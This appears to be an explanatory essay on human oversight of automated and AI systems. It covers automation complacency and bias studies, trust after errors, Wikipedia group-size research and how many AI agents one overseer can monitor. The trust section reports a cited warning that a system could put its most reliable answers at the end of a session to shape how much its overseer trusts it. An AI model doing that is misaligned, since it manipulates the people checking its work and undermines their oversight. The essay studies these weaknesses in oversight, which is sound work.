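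People may also misjudge how good their checks are. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described a time they had used AI to help with code. About 53% described running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

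An overseer who thinks she catches 80% of errors may catch only 30%. After 300 checks that find no errors, she would put the error rate below 1.25%, when it could be as high as 3.3%.

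## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

A long record without errors is a good reason to check a system less. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people reduce their checking more than the evidence justifies. Much of the early work used flight simulations in which a person flies by hand while an automated system monitors for faults.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

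*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

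For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, it switched between the high and low levels every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths for people whose routine kept changing. When watching the system was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So the faults were easy to see, and people missed them only when they had other work.

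This experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, though it is often cited as proof that reliable automation makes people careless. People also monitored poorly when reliability was constantly low. May and colleagues varied the level of reliability in another 1993 experiment and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

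### Errors with an aid and without one

In research reported to NASA in *Automation*, Skitka and Kathleen Mosier asked whether people with an automated aid miss problems they would otherwise notice. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

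The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no instruction on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Skitka had warned participants that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. Yet the students with the aid still did better overall, as Skitka's averages show (the figures for wrong instructions follow from her other averages):

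| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having if all errors did equal harm. But the students would have been better off without it if an error on one of the 12 events where it was wrong did about twice as much harm as a miss on any other event.

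People can rely too much on a system without overestimating its reliability. On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. They thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66) and missed more of the events it didn't report (0.44). Skitka also writes that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations contradicts this, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. This doesn't show that suspicion protected them, because students who checked more would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

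Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and more careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

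Some of the pilots also remembered seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An overseer's honest account of what she checked may therefore be wrong.

Skitka then tested whether instructions would help, using the same simulation with 144 students. She told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. She told a third group to check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions and the second followed 3.31, a difference that could easily be chance. The third group followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others.

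Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced the number of silent events people missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

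### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation for these errors starts with competition for attention. A person who is steering, managing fuel and watching gauges cannot look at everything at once. Steering needs constant small corrections, while an automatically monitored gauge seems to need no attention. So the person looks at the gauges less, and is looking elsewhere when the automation fails. This fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do.

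If attention simply moved to the other tasks, though, people should get better at them. Skitka's students tracked the target no better with the aid than without it, and they didn't find the work easier or say they put in less effort. Some of the attention they took away from the gauges may not have helped them with anything else.

Attention can also lapse when there is little else to do. According to UC Santa Barbara, the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a routine simulated flight while automation navigated and steered. The pilots found long stretches of monitoring draining. Interruptions broke the monotony but also caused lapses, and the pilots' minds wandered even when nothing interrupted them. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored efficiently when it was their only task, but their participants did short sessions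 with frequent faults, while a routine airline flight has far fewer faults to find.

A clean record also leads people to expect fewer errors. Suppose a system gets 4% of outputs wrong, and an overseer catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. If she checks everything, she finds about three errors per 100 outputs. If she checks a random quarter of them, she finds fewer than one on average. Unless she allows for how little she is checking, the system will seem to make a quarter as many errors as before, even though it has not improved, and she may then check even less.

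Rare errors are also harder to spot when a person does look. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who almost never find anything learn to stop searching sooner, because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer.

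The checking rule treats the detection rate *d* as fixed, but this experiment suggests that it falls as the error rate *p* falls. An overseer who measured her detection rate while a system was making many mistakes would overestimate the share she catches after it improves. If the rate fell from 93% to 70%, as it did in the search experiment, she would miss 30% of the errors instead of 7%.

### One account of complacency and bias

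In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey bring these mechanisms together and describe how complacency and automation bias can each develop:

1. A person begins with some tendency to rely on the system. It depends on their personality and attitude to technology, and on how reliable and consistent the system has been.
2. A heavy workload or competing tasks turn that tendency into less attention. The person may look at the raw information less often, or look at it without taking it in.
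3. If the system is right, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that less attention was enough.
4. If the system is wrong, the person may miss a problem or follow bad advice. Noticing the failure makes them more careful for a while.

People can become complacent without deciding to trust a system more. Each time an overseer accepts an output without reading it and no mistake comes to light, she is rewarded for not checking, whether or not the output was correct. Only mistakes that are discovered push her to check more, and a reliable system produces few of them.

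The account also covers people who look straight at the evidence and still miss it. Requiring an overseer to open every document, for example, would only deal with people who don't look. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency. More practice with a system that works may make the problem worse, since most of that practice rewards inattention. Training with deliberately introduced failures gives people a different experience to learn from.

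The whole account is harder to test than its parts because it includes so many factors (personality, workload, reliability and past experience) that it can explain almost any result after the fact. The experiments support individual links, such as the effect of competing tasks, better than they support the whole loop.

### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

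An operator who takes over from a machine needs manual skill and a good sense of how the plant behaves. Both fade without practice, and even an experienced operator gets little practice once the machine runs the plant. She also knows less about the plant's current state, because she hasn't been making the decisions that led to it. Yet she has to step in when something unusual has happened, which is when the job takes the most skill.

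Bainbridge cited wartime research on radar operators, which found that even motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A designer can add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check whether a machine is doing the work well when the company installed it on the grounds that it does the work better than a person.

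Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that early systems relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience.

In terms of the checking rule, Bainbridge argues that automation lowers overseers' detection rate over the years as their skills fade. Each check is then worth less, so overseers who notice their own decline have a reason to check less, even though the system is no safer. Bainbridge's essay draws on examples and earlier research and does not measure how fast skills fade. The simulator experiments can't measure this either, because they last only two hours. Lost skill therefore can't explain their results, but it may add to the problem in jobs that last for years.

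### When is a missed failure complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that most experiments on complacency had not shown that people were complacent, because even a sensible monitor will miss some failures. They wanted researchers to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and compare that with how often people did.

Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and then disappears, as faults did in Skitka's simulation when nobody responded. A person who glances at the gauge every 10 seconds will see every fault, while one who glances every 15 seconds will see two thirds of them but look away from the steering four times a minute instead of six. Missing the remaining third may be better if faults are rare and steering badly has serious consequences.

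An ideal monitor checks each instrument as often as its rate of change and importance justify. People who check less often are complacent, and people who check more often are what Moray called sceptical. Scepticism is also a problem, because the extra checks take time from other work.

By this standard, Parasuraman and colleagues did not show that people were complacent. They counted the failures people caught, which doesn't show how often people looked or should have looked. Participants whose system had constant reliability may have looked too little, or those whose system varied in reliability may have looked too much.

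Skitka's comparison is stronger in one respect, because students without the aid caught nearly every event that the aid missed, so those events were easy enough to catch. But students without the aid had to look at the gauges constantly to do the job, and someone whose aid announces 94% of events has less to gain from each look. Skitka didn't set penalties for errors or for looking, so her results can't show how often it would have been best to look. The pilots' errors have the same limitation.

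As Moray and Inagaki asked, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient over time. If the automation's growing record of success had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient.

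In this model, the best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas under the checking rule a lower error rate justifies fewer checks. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends partly on how the researcher weighs missed errors against time spent checking. An employer has the same difficulty when it accuses a reviewer of carelessness without having said how much time the reviewer should spend to avoid missing an error.

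Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a stricter standard, comparing the readings people opened before accepting an automated diagnosis with all the readings needed to verify it. This measures checking directly, but opening every reading is the best choice only if the burden of checking is small compared with the harm from errors. The early experiments therefore show clearly that people miss more failures when they depend on automation, but give much weaker evidence that those people checked less than they should have.

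### A better AI and less careful recruiters

If people relax as a system improves, a better system could produce worse results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. He gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an AI and randomly varied how good those recommendations were.

Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to simply accept the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved over time. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

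A more accurate system leads to worse results only if people become much less likely to catch its errors. Suppose one AI is wrong on 25% of applications and its users catch half of the errors, so 12.5% of the final decisions are wrong. A second AI is wrong on only 15%. Its users would have to catch fewer than one in six of its errors to do worse overall. If they caught a quarter, half the rate of the first AI's users, only 11.25% of their final decisions would be wrong.

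Dell'Acqua's result is more surprising than the finding that people put in less effort when a system is better. A rational overseer would also put in less effort, but not so much less that her results got worse, unless she cared more about her time than about the decision. The recruiters may have cared more about their time, since someone else would work with the people they chose.

No one appears to have published a direct replication with recruiters. The simulator studies support the finding that attention falls, but they don't show that person and machine together perform worse as the machine improves. Skitka's students did better overall with their aid than without it, although she didn't compare a better aid with a worse one.

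### How trust moves after an error

Experiments on trust after errors seem to contradict the research on complacency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, after letting some of them watch the model make forecasts. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

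These people knew about every mistake because the experimenters showed them the right answers. In the simulators, people had to find the failures themselves and often didn't. So someone can react too harshly to the errors she sees and still rely too much on the system, because she sees so few of them.

Trust also takes time to change. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and asked them repeatedly how much they trusted it. When a pump developed a fault, trust declined over several runs and took time to recover. According to Lee and See's review, a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can learn to work around a constant error.

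In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether the timing and seriousness of an AI's error affect people's trust in it. The 364 online participants imagined they were either looking for military security risks or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Depending on the group, the AI made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last, or a random one in between. In a separate test, 117 people had judged which false alarms were serious. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

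Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, a serious error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error, but in the social media setting there were no significant differences between groups.

The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other is fairly weak. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). They also report an effect size of 0.04 for severity alone, but their other figures imply about 0.01, which is small. Everyone rated the AI right after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no chance to regain trust, while those who saw an early one had since seen 13 correct classifications.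 Freel and colleagues also cite a study of a companion robot that found the opposite pattern, in which serious errors reduced trust more when they came at the start.

One error in 14 is weak evidence of how reliable a classifier is, since it is compatible with any error rate from about 0.2% to 34%. If the classifier is stable, the error's position in the sequence adds no information about its reliability. But a system can change, for instance after an update, and then a recent error is better evidence of how it works now. So giving more weight to recent errors isn't always a mistake.

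A serious error is a good reason to check more even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the error rate, because it shows how much harm an undetected error could do. After the false alarm in the military setting, an overseer could reasonably review every later alert while still believing the classifier is right 93% of the time. A trust rating would not show this extra checking, and Freel and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have checked more.

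They warn that a system could exploit the effect of timing by putting its most reliable answers at the end of a session, though they didn't test this. An overseer can guard against it by keeping a dated record of every error she finds and using the whole record to decide how much to check.

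## What does Wikipedia editing show about checking and group size?

Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every change to its pages, including when editors undo one another's work. *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data* (Burgess and Dunbar, 2024) uses this record to study how strangers check each other. Burgess treats trust as a way to save the work of monitoring, and Robin Dunbar, an Oxford psychologist, is known for arguing that the brain limits how many relationships a person can keep up. They claim that editors return to a page because they mistrust one another's changes, and that the effort this takes limits the size of the group.

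Burgess and Dunbar (2025), in *A Quantitative Model of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, argue that Wikipedia editors gather on a page to contest or alter its text. They call the idea that editors gather because they trust one another enough to work together "completely upside down". In their account, someone starts a page, usually alone, then other people notice it and join in, and a burst of argument follows. The group grows until its members tire of defending their edits and leave, and some time later the cycle starts again. Burgess and Dunbar argue that editors who trusted one another could simply do something else.

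### How the researchers counted groups and disputes

Burgess and Dunbar chose pages at random and based their final results on 827 of them, with just over 260,000 users. Because editing comes in bursts, they divided each page's history into episodes. A new episode began after a gap between edits that was at least a day long and more than ten times the page's recent average. For example, if people had been editing a page every six hours, only a gap of more than 60 hours would end the episode. Group size, *N*, is the number of different usernames among an episode's edits.

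To measure contention, the researchers gave an edit one point if it undid an earlier edit. They gave it another point if its comment contained a phrase that usually signals a complaint, such as "citation needed" or "vandalism", which they call "combative key words" in their preprint. They added up the points for each episode.

They report that contention peaks in groups of about eight editors, with estimates from 7.75 to 8.2 depending on how they averaged. They put the most common group size near four. Groups larger than that become steadily rarer, though a few are very large. A page's subject made no measurable difference to contention, and pages about cabbages or mathematics were as contentious as pages about politics if they had existed for long enough.

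Burgess and Dunbar also asked whether editors watch each other or watch the page. A group of eight has 28 pairs if everyone watches everyone else, but only seven links if everyone just responds to what one person started. The measurements scattered less when the researchers plotted them against *N* than against *N*², which suggests the second pattern, though they concede in the 2025 paper that the data don't clearly rule out the first.

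### A model of joining and leaving

In the model, each editor has a fixed capacity for work, *W*, and deals with the group's *N* members one at a time, so each member gets at most *W*/*N* of the editor's attention. An editor with 40 minutes could give each member ten minutes in a group of four, but only five in a group of eight.

Burgess and Dunbar model joining with the same kinetic energy analogy that Burgess uses in his formula for the checking rate. Activity on the page attracts newcomers, and the attraction grows as the square root of the number of other people involved, so four others attract a newcomer twice as strongly as one does. They model leaving with an exponential from statistical physics. Because more members bring more disputes, each extra member lowers the chance that the group holds together by the same proportion.

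They multiply the two effects to get the probability of a group of size *N*, which is proportional to

√ν × e^(−ν), where ν = 2β(N − 1) / M

Here *M* is the group size at which contention is greatest, and *β* is an efficiency factor. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 1, the values they use for Wikipedia, the curve gives these approximate shares:

| Editors in the group | Joining, √ν | Holding together, e^(−ν) | Share of groups |
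|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 1.66 | 0.06 | 3.0% |
| 16 | 1.94 | 0.02 | 1.3% |

The most common size is where the curve is highest. The logarithm of √ν × e^(−ν) is ½ ln ν − ν, and its slope, 1/(2ν) − 1, is zero when ν = ½. Substituting this into the definition of ν gives

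most common size = 1 + M / (4β)

The curve is a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 3/2, which means that the average value of ν is also 3/2. The average group size is therefore

average size = 1 + 3M / (4β)

For *M* = 8 and *β* = 1, the formula gives a most common group size of 3 and an average of 7, compared with the reported peak near 4 and average near 8. Burgess and Dunbar's table in the 2025 paper also gives 3 for these values, although their text says 4. The difference is small because groups of three are only slightly more common on the curve than groups of four. The formula also treats *N* as continuous, and they expect it to fit worst for small groups. With *M* = 8, a peak at exactly 4 would require a *β* of about 0.67.

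In the 2024 paper, Burgess and Dunbar call *β* a "manual knob" but also say the model has "no free parameters". They set *β* to 1 for all the Wikipedia data and to 0.93 when they leave out automated editors. For human groups in general, the 2025 paper uses 0.875 in one place and 0.75 in another. It also describes a lower *β* as less tolerance of contention, which should make groups smaller, but in the formula a lower *β* makes them larger. The close fit therefore supports the theory less than it would if the theory had fixed *β* in advance.

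A good fit to the curve can't confirm the mechanism either, because different explanations can lead to the same kind of curve. Dunbar had earlier derived a curve of the same family by analogy with molecules in a gas, without referring to trust.

### Does contention measure checking?

Wikipedia's edit history shows when an editor checked a change and undid it, but not when she read a change and agreed with it. If the editors of one page read 100 changes and undo four, and the editors of another read 20 and undo four, both groups get the same contention score, even though the first group checked five times as much. The data files for *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data* have columns for users, issues, the length of episodes and the share of bots, but none for how often anyone read a page. A company's log of approvals also doesn't record how much people read.

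The count also includes edits that may not involve mistrust of another person. An editor can write "citation needed" about a claim she believes. Some of these phrases come from bots, which are programs that label pages, correct spelling and repair citations.

Editors may return to a page for reasons other than mistrust, such as having more to add or seeing the subject in the news. Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *A Promise Theory Perspective on The Role of Intent in Group Dynamics*, deal with this by calling everything from idle curiosity to intense scrutiny "kinetic mistrust". This definition is so broad that almost anyone who returns to a page is mistrustful, so the claim that mistrust brings editors back can hardly be wrong. Testing the narrower claim, that editors return because they expect other people's changes to be bad, would require asking them why they came, or at least recording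 what they read before they acted.

The data show that editors often undo strangers' work on every kind of subject. This fits the idea that people check work when they doubt it, but it doesn't show that doubt caused the checking. An editor might open a page out of interest and only then find something she dislikes.

### Is there a limit at four or eight?

Burgess and Dunbar infer from the peak in group sizes that people are less inclined to join a discussion that already has four members. Their fitted curve implies a much milder effect. About 84% of groups that reach four editors gain a fifth, and about 82% of those that reach eight gain a ninth. Growth becomes slightly less likely with each new member, with no sudden change at four or eight.

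More than 60% of the groups on the fitted curve have more than four editors, and nearly 30% have more than eight. The 2025 paper nevertheless concludes that work groups "are strictly limited in size to around four individuals" and that larger ones fail to coordinate effectively. It also says that four is the most productive size, but the curve it refers to shows only how common each size is, so a group of ten may have written a better article than a group of four.

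The figure of eight is also hard to interpret. Burgess and Dunbar calculated an average group size associated with contention and took it to be the size at which contention peaks. But this average can be high even if members of larger groups are no more quarrelsome. Suppose every member after the first adds the same number of complaints. On the fitted curve, the total number of complaints is then largest for groups of seven. Each group of 12 has more complaints, but there are too few of these groups to match that total. To find out whether disputes get worse as a group grows, the researchers would need to compare complaints per edit, or per editor, across groups of different sizes.

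The group sizes also depend on the rule for dividing up the editing history. Burgess and Dunbar chose the multiple of ten, and a smaller multiple would split some groups in two. The running average gives 60% of its weight to the latest gap, so one long pause can raise it sharply. On a page that people edit every three days, a 29-day pause would not end the episode but would raise the average gap to 18.6 days. The next pause would then have to last more than 186 days to end it. People who edited months apart could therefore count as one group, even if none of them checked another's work.

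The researchers got similar results from different samples of pages, but that can't show what would happen under a different rule for counting group members. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (2018), another study of Wikipedia, counted everyone who had ever edited an article as part of its group. By that rule, the average group on Burgess and Dunbar's 827 pages would have more than 300 members.

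Nobody assigned editors to groups of different sizes, so the study can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of whatever brought people to the page. For example, a politician's resignation may bring many editors to her page at once and also cause the disputes among them.

The end of an episode also does not show that contention drove people away, since an episode ends whenever editing pauses for long enough. Editors may have left because the page was finished for now or because the news had moved on. A better test would check whether individual editors leave sooner after someone undoes their work. Burgess and Dunbar warn that a statistical law may be only a weak guide to how individuals behave, and that their data are evidence for only one phenomenon.

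### The dispute over Dunbar's numbers

Burgess and Dunbar present the Wikipedia results as support for a broader theory of group size. In 1992, Dunbar reported that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He extended the trend to humans and estimated that a person can maintain stable relationships with about 150 people. He and his colleagues later described layers within this network, with about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people. They also found that conversations rarely hold together with more than four people, which is why a peak near four on Wikipedia interested Burgess and Dunbar.

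Burgess and Dunbar connect the Wikipedia data with these layers by applying their formula repeatedly, treating the most common size at one level as the size of greatest contention at the level below. With *β* = 0.875, this produces the series 5, 14, 45.5, 156 and 542, which is close to Dunbar's numbers. With *β* = 1, the value they use for Wikipedia, it produces 3, 8, 28, 108 and 428, which is not close to them. The Wikipedia data cover only the lowest step, so they can't show that the formula works for the larger groups.

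The two also compare the layers with brainwaves. They multiply a frequency by a group size and get 750 for 5 Hz and 150 people, 25 Hz and 30 people, and 150 Hz and 5 people. They admit that this works only if they "cherry pick" from the broad range of frequencies for each type of brainwave, and they call the result "not exactly proof of a connection". Other choices from the same ranges give products from 160 to 2,250. The group of 30 is also not one of the usual layers.

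Researchers have disputed the figure of 150 for years. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation from primates with newer data and methods that allow for how closely species are related. One set of methods gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% confidence intervals running from about 4 to 520. Another gave averages of 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. They concluded that "specifying any one number is futile". They also pointed out that the original 150 was an estimate of an average, although people often quote it as an upper limit.

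Dunbar answers his critics in *The social brain hypothesis* (2024). He argues that primates fall into several grades, each with its own relationship between brain size and group size, so a single line fitted through all of them is misleadingly shallow. He says predictions for humans should use the line for apes. He also argues that critics often use regression to test what determines brain size, when the question is what limits group size.

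Part of this reply applies to Lindenfors and colleagues. They mainly analysed primates in general and repeated the analyses for monkeys and apes together, but did not report a separate line for apes. There are few ape species, though, so an estimate from apes alone would rest on little data. Results in this field also depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Whatever you want* (2019), the same three researchers found that the link between brain size and the number of males in a group could be statistically significant (p = 0.039) or far from significant (p = 0.78), depending on which other factors they included. The link with the number of females was significant throughout. This gives Dunbar's general idea some support but does not establish a particular number for humans.

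Dunbar's second line of evidence is 23 studies of human social networks and communities, which he says confirm a figure of about 150. His earlier review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020), lists personal networks that he and others estimated from sources such as Christmas card lists, phone calls and wedding guests. The averages range from 78 to 250 people, with an overall mean of about 154. This evidence doesn't depend on the primate data. But the length of a Christmas card list reflects custom and the price of stamps as well as brain capacity, and a typical number isn't necessarily a limit. Lindenfors and colleagues cite other researchers who found quite different numbers.

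Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number* (2011), had already questioned whether group size can be inferred from brain size. Lindenfors and colleagues quote them as objecting that this inference ignores the practices and social structures people develop to make up for their limits. Wikipedia has tools of this kind. The page history records who changed what, so an editor doesn't have to remember it, and she can reverse a bad edit without rewriting the text. With worse tools, the same people might have managed only smaller groups.

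The Wikipedia counts do not depend on whether Dunbar's number of 150 is correct. But without Dunbar's theory, there is little reason to think the brain determines the figures of four and eight, because the study did not measure the editors' brains or attention.

### What this means for overseeing AI

The study did not test how people oversee AI output, though the 2025 paper extends its conclusions to technology. The division of attention is the part of the model that applies most easily to AI oversight. If an overseer has an hour a day for checking and takes on twice as many AI agents, she has half as much time for each. But that follows from the fixed hour, and Burgess and Dunbar assumed this division without measuring how editors divided their attention.

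The rest of the model describes people who work as equals. Wikipedia editors can undo one another's changes, and in the model the resulting disputes make them leave. An overseer of AI agents usually makes the final decision, and an agent seldom disputes it when she rejects its work. She also can't gradually stop taking part, as a volunteer can. If checking becomes too much for her, she may stay in the job and approve work without reading it, and a study that counts active members would still include her.

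Bots made about 20% of the edits, so the data include some work alongside machines. When Burgess and Dunbar removed the bots, the average group size fell from 8.2 to 7.6. They suggest that automation makes groups slightly larger because machines tolerate contention better than people. But the bots had counted as members, so removing them would lower the average even if they hadn't affected how people behaved. Most of the bots' work, such as fixing spelling, is also much easier to check than a new program or a legal argument written by an AI model. The 2025 paper leaves open how "artificial reasoning" would change the limits.

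The study therefore gives no reason to cap the number of AI agents per overseer at four or eight. The Wikipedia data don't show detection rates, so they can't show whether the engineer who rewrote Bun could have caught more errors by running fewer than 64 copies of Claude. Experiments that assign people different numbers of machines to watch, and plant errors for them to find, come closer to testing this.

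## How does checking change with the number watched and the number watching?

An overseer can watch more systems or people, or share the checking of the same output with other overseers. The Wikipedia group-size results can't isolate the effect of either change, because every editor who joins a page both checks the others' work and adds work for them to check.

### One overseer with more agents

Suppose an overseer can check 15 outputs an hour, and each of her AI agents produces 10 an hour. Suppose also that 2% of the outputs are wrong, and that she catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks.

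| Agents | Outputs per hour | Checking rate | Errors per hour | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 50 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 200 | 7.5% | 4.0 | 0.24 | 3.76 |

She can check one agent's work with time to spare, but she can keep up with at most one and a half agents. Beyond that limit she still makes 15 checks and catches 0.24 errors an hour, so each extra agent adds 0.2 missed errors an hour, as many as if nobody checked its work. Going from one agent to 20 multiplies her output by 20 and her missed errors by 94.

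An error rate of 2% is above the checking threshold in the earlier example, so every output here is worth checking, but she doesn't have time to check them all. If a missed error costs $500, each extra agent adds $100 an hour in expected losses. It is worth running only if its ten unchecked outputs an hour are worth more than that.

She could also skim every output, which with 20 agents would give her 18 seconds for each. Her 15 careful checks catch only 6% of all the errors, so skimming everything would do better if it caught more than 6%. But skimming reveals mostly obvious errors, and she would probably never find a missing precedent in 18 seconds.

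### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots one person can control the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much of a person's attention each robot takes. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Here the neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set level. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring the robot's performance back up. If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it works, so the fan-out is six.

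This assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a robot often has to wait. The operator may be busy with another one, she may need a moment to work out what is happening, or she may not have noticed the problem. Adding the waiting time *WT* gives

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

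If each robot in the example waits three minutes on average, the fan-out drops from six to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one operator with several drones, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67% when waiting was included, mostly because operators lost track of what was going on. Capacity still fell by 36% with highly automated drones that needed the operator only in exceptional cases.

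An average wait can also hide a long wait for an urgent task. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that in time-critical work, failing to turn to an urgent task soon enough can be catastrophic. The formula is also fairly rough. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a more accurate model than earlier ones, which commonly rely on neglect time.

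Neglect time is hard to measure for AI agents. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood base their version of the formula on activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A coding agent may work for an hour without asking anything but have made a mistake in the fifth minute, and the overseer gets no signal that she has neglected it for too long.

In the worked example, each agent finishes an output every six minutes. An overseer who glances at each one for 18 seconds has a fan-out of 20, while one who spends four minutes properly checking each has a fan-out of 1.5. So a claim that someone can handle 20 agents means little unless we know how thoroughly she checks each output.

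### People running several AI agents

Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person could read at most 29% of the code from one agent writing without pause.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who often run several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three. Most had never run more than five, though one had handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so agents waited for an answer, much as Cummings and Mitchell's drones did. One developer kept up by reading the agents' notes without looking at the code.

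Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the work, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on a set of six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes on another set without it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, of 6 (average) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
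| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |

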